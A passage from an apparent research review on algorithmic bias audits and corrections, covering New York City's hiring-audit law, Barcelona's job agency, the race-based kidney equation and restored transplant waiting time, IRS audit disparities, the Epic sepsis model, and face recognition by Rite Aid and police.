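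When Gerchick and colleagues did this for the published audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. They also tried assuming that the missing applicants were split among the groups in the same proportions as the others. In the example, 150 of the 300 would then be women, and the lowest possible ratio would be 0.83. On this assumption, the share of published ratios that could have been below 0.8 fell to 28%. This is still a worst case for each group, so 28% is the share of ratios for which the audits could not rule out adverse impact, not the share of tools that had it.

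Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on these issues, but the team published its data and code, so others can check the counts.

### Employers that publish nothing

Most employers have not posted an audit. In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Eleven employers had posted both.

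Wright and colleagues did not establish that the law covers all 391 employers, so these figures do not show a 5% compliance rate, although *Applied and Filtered*, a 2026 paper discussed below, calls all 391 "covered employers". An employer with no audit may not use such software, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its use, or may be breaking the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*. Of the 26 employers who answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

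Some evidence suggests that employers withhold bad results. Auditors told the researchers' colleagues in interviews that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, and that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. One employer took down an audit that had shown ratios below 0.8. Wright and colleagues could not find out why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York. Still, employers have a clear incentive to withhold bad results, because a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much larger discrimination case.

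The city was poorly placed to detect violations of the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the agency responsible, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the agency had reviewed the postings of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The agency relied on complaints, but 75% of the calls the auditors made to the city's hotline to file one never reached the agency.

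The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has also gained money, staff and a new research division under a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. More employers may therefore publish audits. Better enforcement alone would not make the audits more informative, because random scores, pooled data and median cut-offs can all be within the rules.

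### Whether the law has changed hiring

None of this work measured who got hired. Wright and colleagues concluded in 2024 that null compliance made it impossible to know whether the law was reducing discrimination, increasing it, or just making it harder to monitor. Gerchick and colleagues tried to compare 2023 audits with those from 2024, but only 13 of 25 reports had a successor. Some of the new reports reused the old data, and few gave a version number that would show whether the tool had changed. A higher impact ratio in the second year could result from a fairer tool, a different set of applicants or a different calculation.

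One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York to comply with the law, though it used them elsewhere. Whether applicants benefited depends on how the people who replaced the tools made their decisions, which nobody was required to audit.

To study hiring outcomes, researchers would need to know which employers use covered tools, including those that publish nothing. They could then compare changes in whom these employers hired with changes at similar employers outside the city. The city has the power to collect some of this information, and New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Employees already have the job, so the study may not show how the tools affect rejected applicants.

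### A public employment agency in Barcelona

An auditor with access to an organisation's own files can examine more than the tool itself. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, using about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each record pairs a candidate with a vacancy. An analyst at the agency turns an employer's request into search terms, runs the search on TalentClue, a commercial platform, and picks a shortlist from the results. The employer then decides whom to hire.

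Women made up 51.5% of the registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that is not statistically significant. The shortlists looked less equal once Galdón-Clavell separated the vacancies by type.

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
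| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |

In vacancies below €15,000, women and men had almost the same chance. Women were also matched to vacancies that paid on average €1,147 a year less than those matched to men, and the difference held within 15 of 20 sectors. As at pymetrics, an average over many jobs hid gaps in particular jobs, in this case those with higher pay and longer hours.

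Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of the overall figures would have found the system fair. That is true of the hiring figures, but perhaps not of the shortlisting figures, which are closer to what Local Law 144 would measure. In 2017, about 18% of candidates were shortlisted, and the rates for men and women differed by 6.5 percentage points. Rates of roughly 21% and 15% would fit those numbers and give an impact ratio of about 0.7, so even a crude audit that year would probably have flagged a disparity. By 2022 the gap had shrunk to 1.3 points, but the share of candidates shortlisted had also halved, so the same rough calculation gives a ratio of nearly 0.87.

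The agency's records contain no mention of a correction that could explain the improvement. If someone had introduced one in 2019, anyone making a simple before-and-after comparison would have credited it with the improvement.

The files cannot show who or what produced the gaps. They contain nothing about candidates' skills or experience, and 24% of them lack the person's gender. TalentClue would not reveal how it ranks people, the agency kept no record of the analysts' search terms, and the platform let analysts filter by sex and age. Even the equality in hiring is uncertain, because the agency did not systematically collect what happened after it sent a shortlist to an employer. The dataset also contains no candidates aged 55 and over, which may be due to how it was prepared.

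The paper recommends continuous monitoring in addition to periodic audits. The changes between 2017 and 2022 support this recommendation, although Galdón-Clavell's company would profit from it. An annual audit that reuses last year's data, as some in New York did, would miss such changes.

### Legal duties to audit

As of December 2026, no general duty to audit hiring software for bias is in force across the United States or the European Union. The EU's AI Act treats such software as high-risk and will require risk management, human oversight and monitoring after release, but legislators have postponed these duties. Galdón-Clavell gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for hiring systems, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives August 2, 2028 for other high-risk systems. In the United States, Illinois, California and Colorado have adopted rules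 on automated decisions, and PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes increasingly complex obligations for employers there. Courts may put more pressure on vendors than audit laws do. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that applicants could sue Workday, which sells screening software, as an agent of the employers that use it. In May 2025, the judge allowed applicants aged 40 and over to bring age-discrimination claims together. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

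## Measured changes in outcomes after a biased formula was corrected

Kidney transplant data show outcomes better than hiring data, which usually stop at a recommendation or a shortlist. A national database in the United States covers the waiting list, transplants and deaths of people who were waiting. Researchers have used it to study what happened after the transplant system dropped a formula that made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were.

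### How a race term cost patients waiting time

Doctors usually estimate kidney function from a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste compound that the kidneys filter out. A lower estimate means worse kidney function. In the United States, a patient can begin building up waiting time for a transplant once the estimate falls to about 20, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, or once they start dialysis. Waiting time largely determines a patient's place in the queue for a kidney from a deceased donor.

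A widely used equation published in 1999 also included race. According to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026), its developers reasoned that Black people have more muscle on average and that muscle produces creatinine. The equation therefore multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.21. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) reports that a later equation multiplied it by 1.159.

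Suppose a Black patient and a white patient have the same creatinine level, age and sex, and the equation without the race term gives both of them 18. The white patient can start to build up waiting time because 18 is below the cutoff of 20. The race term raises the Black patient's result to 18 × 1.21 ≈ 21.8, which is above the cutoff. The Black patient's result reaches 20 only when the figure without the race term has dropped to 20 / 1.21 ≈ 16.5. If that figure falls by two points a year, the Black patient qualifies about 1.7 years later than a white patient with the same blood tests.

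### From a new equation to restored time

Obayemi and colleagues describe a dispute among specialists over whether the race term was a mistake. Some saw removing it as an unscientific concession to campaigners, while others objected that a yes-or-no category for race ignored ancestry and social conditions. In 2021, a task force set up by two American kidney organisations recommended an equation without race. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for the national waiting list, banned race-based equations from July 27, 2022.

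The ban helped patients who had yet to qualify, but it did not restore lost waiting time to those already on the list. A second policy took effect on January 5, 2023, and gave hospitals a year to review their lists and claim lost time for Black patients. The network's board had approved it unanimously, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*. Under the rule described by Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024) in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, the hospital had to document a date on which the patient's result was above 20 with the race term and would have been 20 or less without it. The patient's waiting time then started from that date.

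For example, a patient who joined the list in January 2022 might have had a blood test in March 2020 that gave 22 with the race term and 19 without it. The policy would add 22 months to that patient's waiting time.

### What the interrupted time series found

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published the main national study of this policy in March 2026, HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026) reports. They used an *interrupted time series*, a method that estimates the trend before a change, extends it past the date of the change, and compares it with what really happened. A standard version is

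rate = a + b × (months since the start) + c × (0 before the change, 1 after) + d × (months since the change).

Here a is the starting level, b is the trend before the change, c is the jump at the change, and d is any difference in the trend afterwards.

Suppose the transplant rate starts at 30 per 1,000 and rises by 0.2 a month. After 12 months, it would be 32.4. If a policy begins that month and the rate is instead 37.7, the jump is 5.3. If the rate then keeps rising by 0.2 a month, its average for the second year will be 7.7 higher than for the first. Someone who compared only the two averages would attribute all 7.7 to the policy, although the earlier trend would have produced 2.4 of it anyway.

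The study covered 181,314 candidates, of whom 56,344 were Black, and transplants from January 2022 to June 2025. In that time 21,119 people had waiting time restored. The median was 1.7 years, and the total came to 51,061 years. HCPLive gives the main estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Black candidates | All other candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in transplants per 1,000 listings | +5.3 (3.5 to 7.0) | −0.6 (−1.8 to 0.7) |
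| Monthly trend afterwards | −0.10 (−0.17 to −0.03) | −0.10 (−0.15 to −0.05) |

(HCPLive prints the −0.6 without its minus sign, but the interval only makes sense with it.)

Black candidates' transplant rate jumped when the policy began, and the rate for everyone else did not change detectably. The rate later fell equally fast among Black candidates and candidates whom the policy did not affect, so something common to both groups probably caused the decline, rather than the benefit wearing off as people with restored waiting time received kidneys and left the list.

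The comparison with other candidates also makes it less likely that a general change in transplant medicine produced the jump. It can't rule out other changes that affected only Black patients, such as the ban on race-based equations, which came into force less than six months before the policy, in the middle of the only year of pre-policy data. Hospitals also submitted their claims gradually during 2023, so the true pattern may have been a rise over several months rather than a jump on one date.

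### Whether other patients lost out

L. Ebony Boulware, who was not involved in the study, wrote that better access for Black patients did not seem to have come at other patients' expense, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test*. This reasonably describes the transplant rates, but restoring waiting time does not increase the supply of kidneys, so moving one patient up the queue still moves someone else down.

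There were about 2.2 times as many non-Black candidates as Black candidates. If every extra kidney for a Black patient had come from the non-Black group, that group's rate would have fallen by roughly 5.3 / 2.2 = 2.4 per 1,000 listings. The confidence interval stops at −1.8, so the loss seems to have been smaller than 2.4, probably because the supply of kidneys was growing. American hospitals did about 11% more transplants in the two years after July 2022 than in the two years before. Non-Black patients may still have received fewer of the additional kidneys than they would have under the old waiting-list order.

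Black patients gained from the correction, so it wasn't levelling down. If the old order was wrong, the correction also wasn't unfair to the patients who moved down, since they had been ahead only because the formula had delayed someone else.

### Transplants rose, but deaths fell for everyone

*2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compared the two years before the July 2022 ban with the two years after it. The second period overlaps with the restoration of waiting time, so the figures reflect both policies. The figures for transplants within a year of listing cover only one year before the ban and one year after it.

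| | Black | White | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all kidney transplants, before | 28.4% | 42.6% | 19.7% | 7.3% |
| After | 30.2% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 7.6% |
| Deceased-donor transplant within a year of listing, before | 23.7% | 20.6% | 23.0% | 18.0% |
| After | 26.9% | 21.8% | 23.9% | 21.3% |
| Deaths per 100 patient-years on the list, before | 5.14 | 6.35 | 5.81 | 5.01 |
| After | 4.27 | 5.17 | 4.14 | 4.47 |

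Transplants to Black patients rose by 18%, from 13,993 to 16,488, while transplants to everyone else rose by 8%. If transplants to Black patients had also risen by 8%, Black patients would have received about 1,400 fewer kidneys. That is only a rough estimate of the two policies' effect, partly because the number of Black patients joining the list was also growing faster.

The other rows show that comparing a single group before and after a policy change can be misleading. Black candidates' chance of a transplant within a year rose by 3.2 percentage points, but Asian candidates' chance also rose, and neither policy was meant to help them. Deaths fell by 17% among Black candidates and by 19% among white candidates, so Li warns that the policy may not have caused the fall in deaths.

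Some of Li's other results better match the new equation's expected main effect, which is to let Black patients qualify before their kidneys fail completely. The share of Black candidates who joined the list before starting dialysis rose from 25.4% to 28.6%, and the share of Black recipients who got a kidney before dialysis rose from 11.5% to 15.0%.

Lyden and colleagues reached similar conclusions after adjusting for differences in candidates' health, insurance and education. In the 14 months after the January 2023 policy, the rate of deceased-donor transplants rose significantly for Black candidates but not for similar candidates of other races. Deaths on the waiting list were declining, with no apparent difference between the groups.

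None of these studies measured whether the restored waiting time saved lives. Obayemi and colleagues write that it "undoubtedly saved the lives" of Black patients, and they may be right, since many patients die within a few years of starting dialysis. Deaths on the waiting list are a poor measure, because patients who receive a kidney leave the list. To measure lives saved, researchers would have to follow all candidates for years, whether or not they received a transplant. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* also says that longer-term outcomes need more study.

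### Why most Black candidates got no time back

Only about a third of Black candidates had any waiting time restored. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026) reports that a separate study by Jesse Schold put the share at 32% of listings in the policy's first year. Most of the candidates who had time restored were still waiting in June 2025. By then, 7,484 of them (35%) had received a kidney.

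Obayemi and colleagues examined what happened at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, the largest transplant centre in Illinois, where 274 Black patients were on the list for review:

| Result of the review | Patients |
|---|---|
| Waiting time restored | 109 |
| No qualifying laboratory results on file | 104 |
| Already transplanted | 26 |
| Removed from the list | 26 |
| Died | 9 |

Obayemi and colleagues call all 274 patients eligible, but nobody knows how many of the 104 without the right laboratory results lost time because of the formula. Some probably lost none, since many people discover that they have kidney disease only when they need emergency dialysis, and the formula couldn't have delayed them if they had no earlier blood test. Others may have had blood tests years earlier at a clinic or emergency department whose records the transplant centre could not access.

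The second group has a legitimate complaint, because the policy required proof that patients with regular care could find more easily. Schold found that centres varied in how many of their candidates received credit, which may have been because some searched harder or had more patients who qualified. Khazanchi also suggested that some centres had more resources for searching old records. Obayemi and colleagues recommend staff to help patients find old results.

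Neither policy helps people who died before 2023 or never got onto a waiting list. In ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates*, the kidney specialist Pranav Garimella says getting onto the list is still the challenge, and not only for Black patients.

### What the kidney case can say about AI

The kidney formula is a fixed equation, not a machine-learning model. Researchers estimated its coefficients from patient data, but everyone could see the race term, and anyone with a patient's old blood test could calculate exactly how it had changed that patient's result. In a machine-learning model, race may influence the score through dozens of other variables, and the vendor may keep the model secret or have since replaced it. To work out which patients were harmed and how, a hospital would need the old version of the model and the data it had used for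 each patient.

The correction also came with restitution, which is unusual. A company that corrects a hiring model, for example, normally does nothing for the applicants the old version rejected. The estimated increase of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings came when hospitals began to restore lost waiting time, so it does not measure the effect of the new equation alone. The kidney case is therefore good evidence that correcting a biased formula and compensating the people it delayed can change a real outcome, but weaker evidence about correction without compensation.

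Removing the race term could also have drawbacks, because doctors use the same estimate for other decisions. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health* (Tipton, Leas and Flores, 2023), a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes an analysis in which 38% of Black patients would receive a lower dose of common medicines, with unknown consequences. In another analysis, fewer Black patients would qualify for cancer trials. Both analyses are calculations from existing data, so they show which patients a new estimate would affect but not whether anyone was harmed.

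### A health-cost algorithm with no follow-up of patients

The evidence about outcomes is much weaker for the best-known correction of a machine-learning model in medicine. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, examined a commercial algorithm that helps choose patients for extra care. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the study covered 49,618 primary care patients at an academic hospital, including 6,079 Black patients. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million Americans a year.

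The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. It did not use race, but the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Suppose a white patient and a Black patient have the same five chronic illnesses, and the algorithm correctly predicts that the white patient will cost $10,000 and the Black patient $8,000. A hospital that offers extra care to patients above $9,000 will accept only the white patient, because the algorithm predicts cost instead of illness.

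Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the developer to change the algorithm to predict a combination of cost and health. They measured bias by how many more chronic illnesses Black patients had than white patients with the same score, and the new version reduced that excess by 84%.

The researchers also used a simulation to estimate how many Black patients the old version was leaving out. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The Black share of patients automatically selected for extra care rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase estimates the effect of removing the bias completely, and is neither a count of patients who received care nor a result of the new version.

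Reviewers have described this study in contradictory ways. Tipton and colleagues write that the new algorithms significantly increased Black patients' access to care, but that result came from recalculating past records, not from a change in care. Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, place the study among those in which no effect could be observed, which overlooks the large fall in measured bias.

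No one seems to have published a measurement of whether more Black patients entered a care programme after the developer changed the algorithm, or whether their health improved. To find out, a researcher would need enrolment and health records from hospitals that switched to the new version and from hospitals that did not.

### Tax audits

The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), had a different reason to measure the effect of its correction, because it had promised to publish the results. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University and the Treasury found that Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely as others to be audited. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* reports that they used about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and addresses.

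Nearly 80% of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for workers on low and moderate incomes. Black taxpayers made 21% of these claims but faced 43% of the audits, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS chief racial disparities in audits addressed within year*. The ratio between the audit rates is therefore

(43 / 21) / (57 / 79) ≈ 2.8.

Black claimants were about 2.8 times as likely to face an audit as other claimants of the same credit. Some of the harm falls on people who have done nothing wrong, because a family entitled to the credit can lose it if it can't cope with the paperwork.

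The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) describes several causes. The IRS checks whether a claimant is related to a child using records such as birth certificates, which are more often incomplete for Black taxpayers, especially unmarried parents. Some of the agency's selection models were out of date. Congress and government watchdogs had also pressed it to examine more claims of this credit.

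The way the IRS judged past audits could have reinforced the problem. *Tax Enforcement*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, explains that many of these audits end when the taxpayer does not answer a letter. IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond. If the IRS uses past results to choose whom to audit, it may pick people who resemble those who didn't answer rather than those who broke the rules.

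IRS officials also blamed tax preparers who file false claims for their clients. The committee could not verify this. The IRS estimated that 26% of the claimants who used high-risk preparers were Black. Even if the IRS had audited only these preparers' clients, chosen at random, Black taxpayers would have faced about 26% of the audits rather than 43%.

### What the IRS changed and what it measured

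In *Prepared Remarks* (2023), Werfel, the head of the IRS, announced that the agency would change its audits in three ways starting in October 2023. It would substantially reduce postal audits of people claiming credits such as the EITC, update the automated risk score that helps select them, and test two other ways of choosing cases and report the results publicly. Werfel expected to know the effects several months after the 2024 filing season.

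In May 2024, Werfel said that the IRS had dramatically reduced the number of these audits and changed its selection criteria, Time reported. That September, the Treasury committee still could not assess whether the changes would work. The latest public assessment appears to be *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), by TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the IRS. TIGTA reported that, as of May 2025, the IRS had tested two new selection models but did not yet have results. It recommended that the IRS define how it would measure success in reducing racial disparities and monitor its progress.

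The cut in audits probably reduced harm even if the selection did not become any fairer. The IRS closed nearly 260,000 EITC audits in fiscal year 2022, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Purge of Bias in Low-Income Audits Threatened by GOP Cuts*. If 43% of them were of Black taxpayers, that was about 112,000 audits. Halving the total would spare about 56,000 Black claimants an audit, but Black claimants would still be 2.8 times as likely as other claimants to be audited. The government would also catch fewer mistaken or fraudulent claims.

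Measuring only the ratio among claimants would show no improvement, and counting only the audits of Black taxpayers could make the programme seem fairer when it had only become smaller. The IRS could report both figures, using the same estimates of race as the original study. It could also compare the two trial methods directly with its usual one. This would be especially useful because the other changes took effect together, so a later fall in the overall gap would not show which of them had worked.

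### What reviews of the health evidence contain

Tipton and colleagues screened 11,500 references and found 58 studies that met their criteria. Of these, 44 tested a way to reduce racial or ethnic bias in a health algorithm. One of the 44 was a randomised trial, 17 studied patient groups or periods before and after a change, and 26 compared models or simulations.

In a typical modelling study, researchers use past patients' records to calculate what the old and new formulas would have recommended. Differences between patients can't distort the comparison, because both formulas are applied to the same people. But this method doesn't measure what doctors would have done with the new recommendation. At least one of the 17 other studies, Obermeyer's, doesn't measure this either.

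The single trial, from 2013, tested whether genetic information could improve the dosing of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Genetically guided dosing was no better overall than ordinary dosing and worked less well for Black patients than for white patients. Tipton and colleagues conclude that adding the genetic variables would have worsened the disparity. Though only one trial, it shows why a plausible improvement needs testing on patients.

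The review also includes some research on outcomes after hospitals started using a new algorithm that was not a correction for bias. One study followed American lung transplant candidates before and after 2005, when a score began to determine who got priority. In the earlier period, 43.8% of Black candidates and 30.8% of white candidates died or became too sick for a transplant within three years. In the later period, both rates were much lower and nearly equal, at 14.0% and 13.3%. Because the study compared two five-year periods and had no group that continued under the old system, other changes in care or in who joined the list may explain part of the improvement.

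Tipton and colleagues found that most studies reported some benefit from mitigation, but could not tell whether any type of correction was generally better than the others. More than half of the studies removed race from a formula, most often the kidney equation. Those results offer little guidance for a model that never used race, such as the health-cost algorithm.

The review by Gadhoumi and colleagues came out in 2026 but covers only studies published by November 2022, while Tipton and colleagues included some from 2023. All 35 studies in the review used past records, and none tested a correction in real clinical use. About 85% reported that their correction was effective. But the researchers who proposed each correction also decided what counted as success, and none of them asked patients or clinicians how large an improvement would have to be to matter. Gadhoumi and colleagues also suspect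 that failed corrections are less likely to be published.

A third review, *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models* (Sasseville, Ouellet and colleagues, 2025), examined 17 studies of primary care and suggests that attempts to correct bias can fail. In one study, two methods for correcting a heart-disease model widened the differences between groups' error rates and made its predictions less reliable overall. In another, researchers tried to correct a model of postnatal depression trained on records that showed higher rates among white women. Surveys suggested that doctors might have been missing more cases among Black women. If so, a model could match the records perfectly and still overlook the women who most needed help.

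### Hospitals that test models already in use

Some hospitals check their own systems. Mackin, Major and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net*, tested two predictive models in the electronic records of New York City's public hospitals. Gupta, Sasaki and Crase, in *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, tested a model that the University of California, Davis developed to manage its patients' health. Such checks are valuable because hundreds of hospitals used a sepsis model before anyone had independently evaluated it. But it is hard to find a published study in which a hospital corrected a model already in use and then reported whether patients' health improved.

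A hospital group could run such a study without a national database by introducing the corrected model at different clinics in different months, in random order, and recording who received treatment and how they fared. The clinics still using the old version would show what would have happened without the correction. The kidney policy took effect everywhere on the same day, so Khazanchi and colleagues had to compare Black candidates with candidates of other races instead.

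## Case reports of systems trusted beyond their validation

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of electronic patient records, before anyone had independently evaluated it. It is one of several systems that organisations trusted more than testing justified. Reports on such cases can show how a particular failure happened and whether work on bias influenced the decision to deploy.

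### A sepsis model tested against the wrong target

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can kill quickly, so doctors want to start antibiotics early. Epic built its sepsis model from about 405,000 patient records collected at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic told customers that the model had an *area under the curve* of 0.76 to 0.83. The area under the curve is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

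*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations in Michigan. The area under the curve was only 0.63, which *Augmentation or erosion?* cites as an example of a deployed model that poorly distinguishes patients who have a condition from those who do not. The table shows the model's results at a threshold within the range that Epic recommended.

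| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and seven out of eight alerts were false. It correctly flagged 843 patients with sepsis, but doctors had recognised many of these cases without it. Only 183 of the 843 had not received antibiotics in time, so the alerts could have sped up treatment for at most 7% of all patients with sepsis.

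Epic had tested the model partly against the wrong target, because it used billing codes to decide which patients counted as having sepsis. The model's inputs also included orders for antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a model can score well by flagging patients whom doctors already suspect are infected. Kamran and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that the model ranked patients about as well as chance before clinicians had acted on a suspicion of sepsis.

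Epic objected that the Michigan researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. In 2022 the company changed the definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. Each hospital that follows this advice has a somewhat different model, so a good result at one hospital doesn't show that the revised model works at another.

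Even the original model may have helped in some places. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi et al., 2022) reports a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients in Cleveland. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours when staff could see the alerts and 3.0 hours when they could not. An emergency department may benefit more from a mediocre warning than a ward does, because its staff know little about a new patient.

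Work on bias does not seem to have influenced hospitals' decisions to adopt the model. Cross and colleagues list the model as a case where real patients differed from those in the training data, a mismatch that can affect some groups more than others. But a bias audit could easily have failed to detect the main problem, because if the model had missed exactly two thirds of cases in every group, there would have been no gap between groups.

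### Face recognition in Rite Aid's shops

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, did even less testing. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023), the company used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to identify people it suspected of theft or other wrongdoing. Staff added pictures of suspects to a database, many of them blurry stills from security cameras. When the software matched a customer to a picture, employees got an alert on their phones.

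The commission alleged that Rite Aid had not checked the software's accuracy before installing it and did not monitor false matches. One supplier expressly declined in its contract to guarantee accuracy. In one five-day period, the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single suspect in over 130 shops across the country. Counting the alerts would have made it obvious that most were wrong.

Employees followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or accused them in front of friends and family. In one shop they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. False matches were more likely in areas where the largest group of residents was Black or Asian than in areas where it was white.

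Under the settlement, Rite Aid may not use face recognition for surveillance for five years, and it had to delete the pictures and any algorithms built from them. The company disputed the allegations and described the programme as a pilot in a limited number of shops that had ended years earlier. No court ruled on the facts. If the commission was right, Rite Aid used the system for eight years without an audit or bias correction.

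### Wrongful arrests in the United States

When police use face recognition, they usually submit a photograph of an unknown suspect, and the software returns the most similar faces from a database of known people. If the suspect is not in the database, every face returned belongs to the wrong person. Lookalikes are more likely in larger databases. If the software wrongly matched two strangers once in a million comparisons, a search of 19 million photographs would produce 19 false matches on average.

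In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours over the theft of watches from a shop. A facial recognition search using a poor-quality still from the shop's camera had returned his driving-licence photograph. A security contractor who had not witnessed the theft had then picked him out of a set of photographs.

This second identification added very little evidence. Face recognition selects people who resemble the suspect, so a witness is likely to pick such a person from a line-up, guilty or not. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face recognition result, or on a line-up that simply follows from one.

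The Washington Post counted at least eight such wrongful arrests in the United States by January 2025. Most of the people arrested were Black. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for carjacking in 2023. More cases have emerged since. Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail in 2025 over a bank fraud in North Dakota, although her bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time.

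The accounts of these arrests mostly describe officers who skipped ordinary checks, such as confirming an alibi, rather than officers reassured by a bias audit. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, Guariglia (2025) argues in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* that face recognition is too dangerous whether or not it is fully accurate. The arrests support part of this argument, because a less biased algorithm would probably spread false matches more evenly, but an officer who treats a match as proof would still arrest the wrong person.

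### A British correction that lasted a month

British police measured the bias in their system and briefly corrected it. Forces use software from the German company Cognitec to search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an official test.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test in which researchers photographed 401 volunteers, mostly extras from acting agencies and police cadets, and searched for them among roughly 180,000 custody photographs. The database also included a picture of the volunteer in some searches but not others. The *threshold* is how similar two faces must be before the software reports a match. A false positive here is a search that returns a match even though the volunteer is not in the database.

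| Threshold | True matches found | False positives, everyone | False positives, Black women | False positives, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, false positives were about 100 times as common for Black women as for white women. At 0.70 they were about five times as common, but 72% of searches for Black women produced false positives, up from 10% at 0.80. Lowering the threshold to reduce the ratio would therefore create many more false suspects. Raising it to 0.90 eliminated false positives, but the software then found fewer of the true matches for Black people (87%) than for white (91%) or Asian people (98%).

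A false positive puts a person in the database at risk, and that person usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the submitted photograph. The laboratory estimated the demographic makeup of these false matches if searches followed the pattern of police arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would be 27% of the top false candidates, although they account for about 7% of the arrests used in the estimate. Black women would be 9% of the top false candidates and account for 1% of the arrests, while white men would be 29% and account for 69%.

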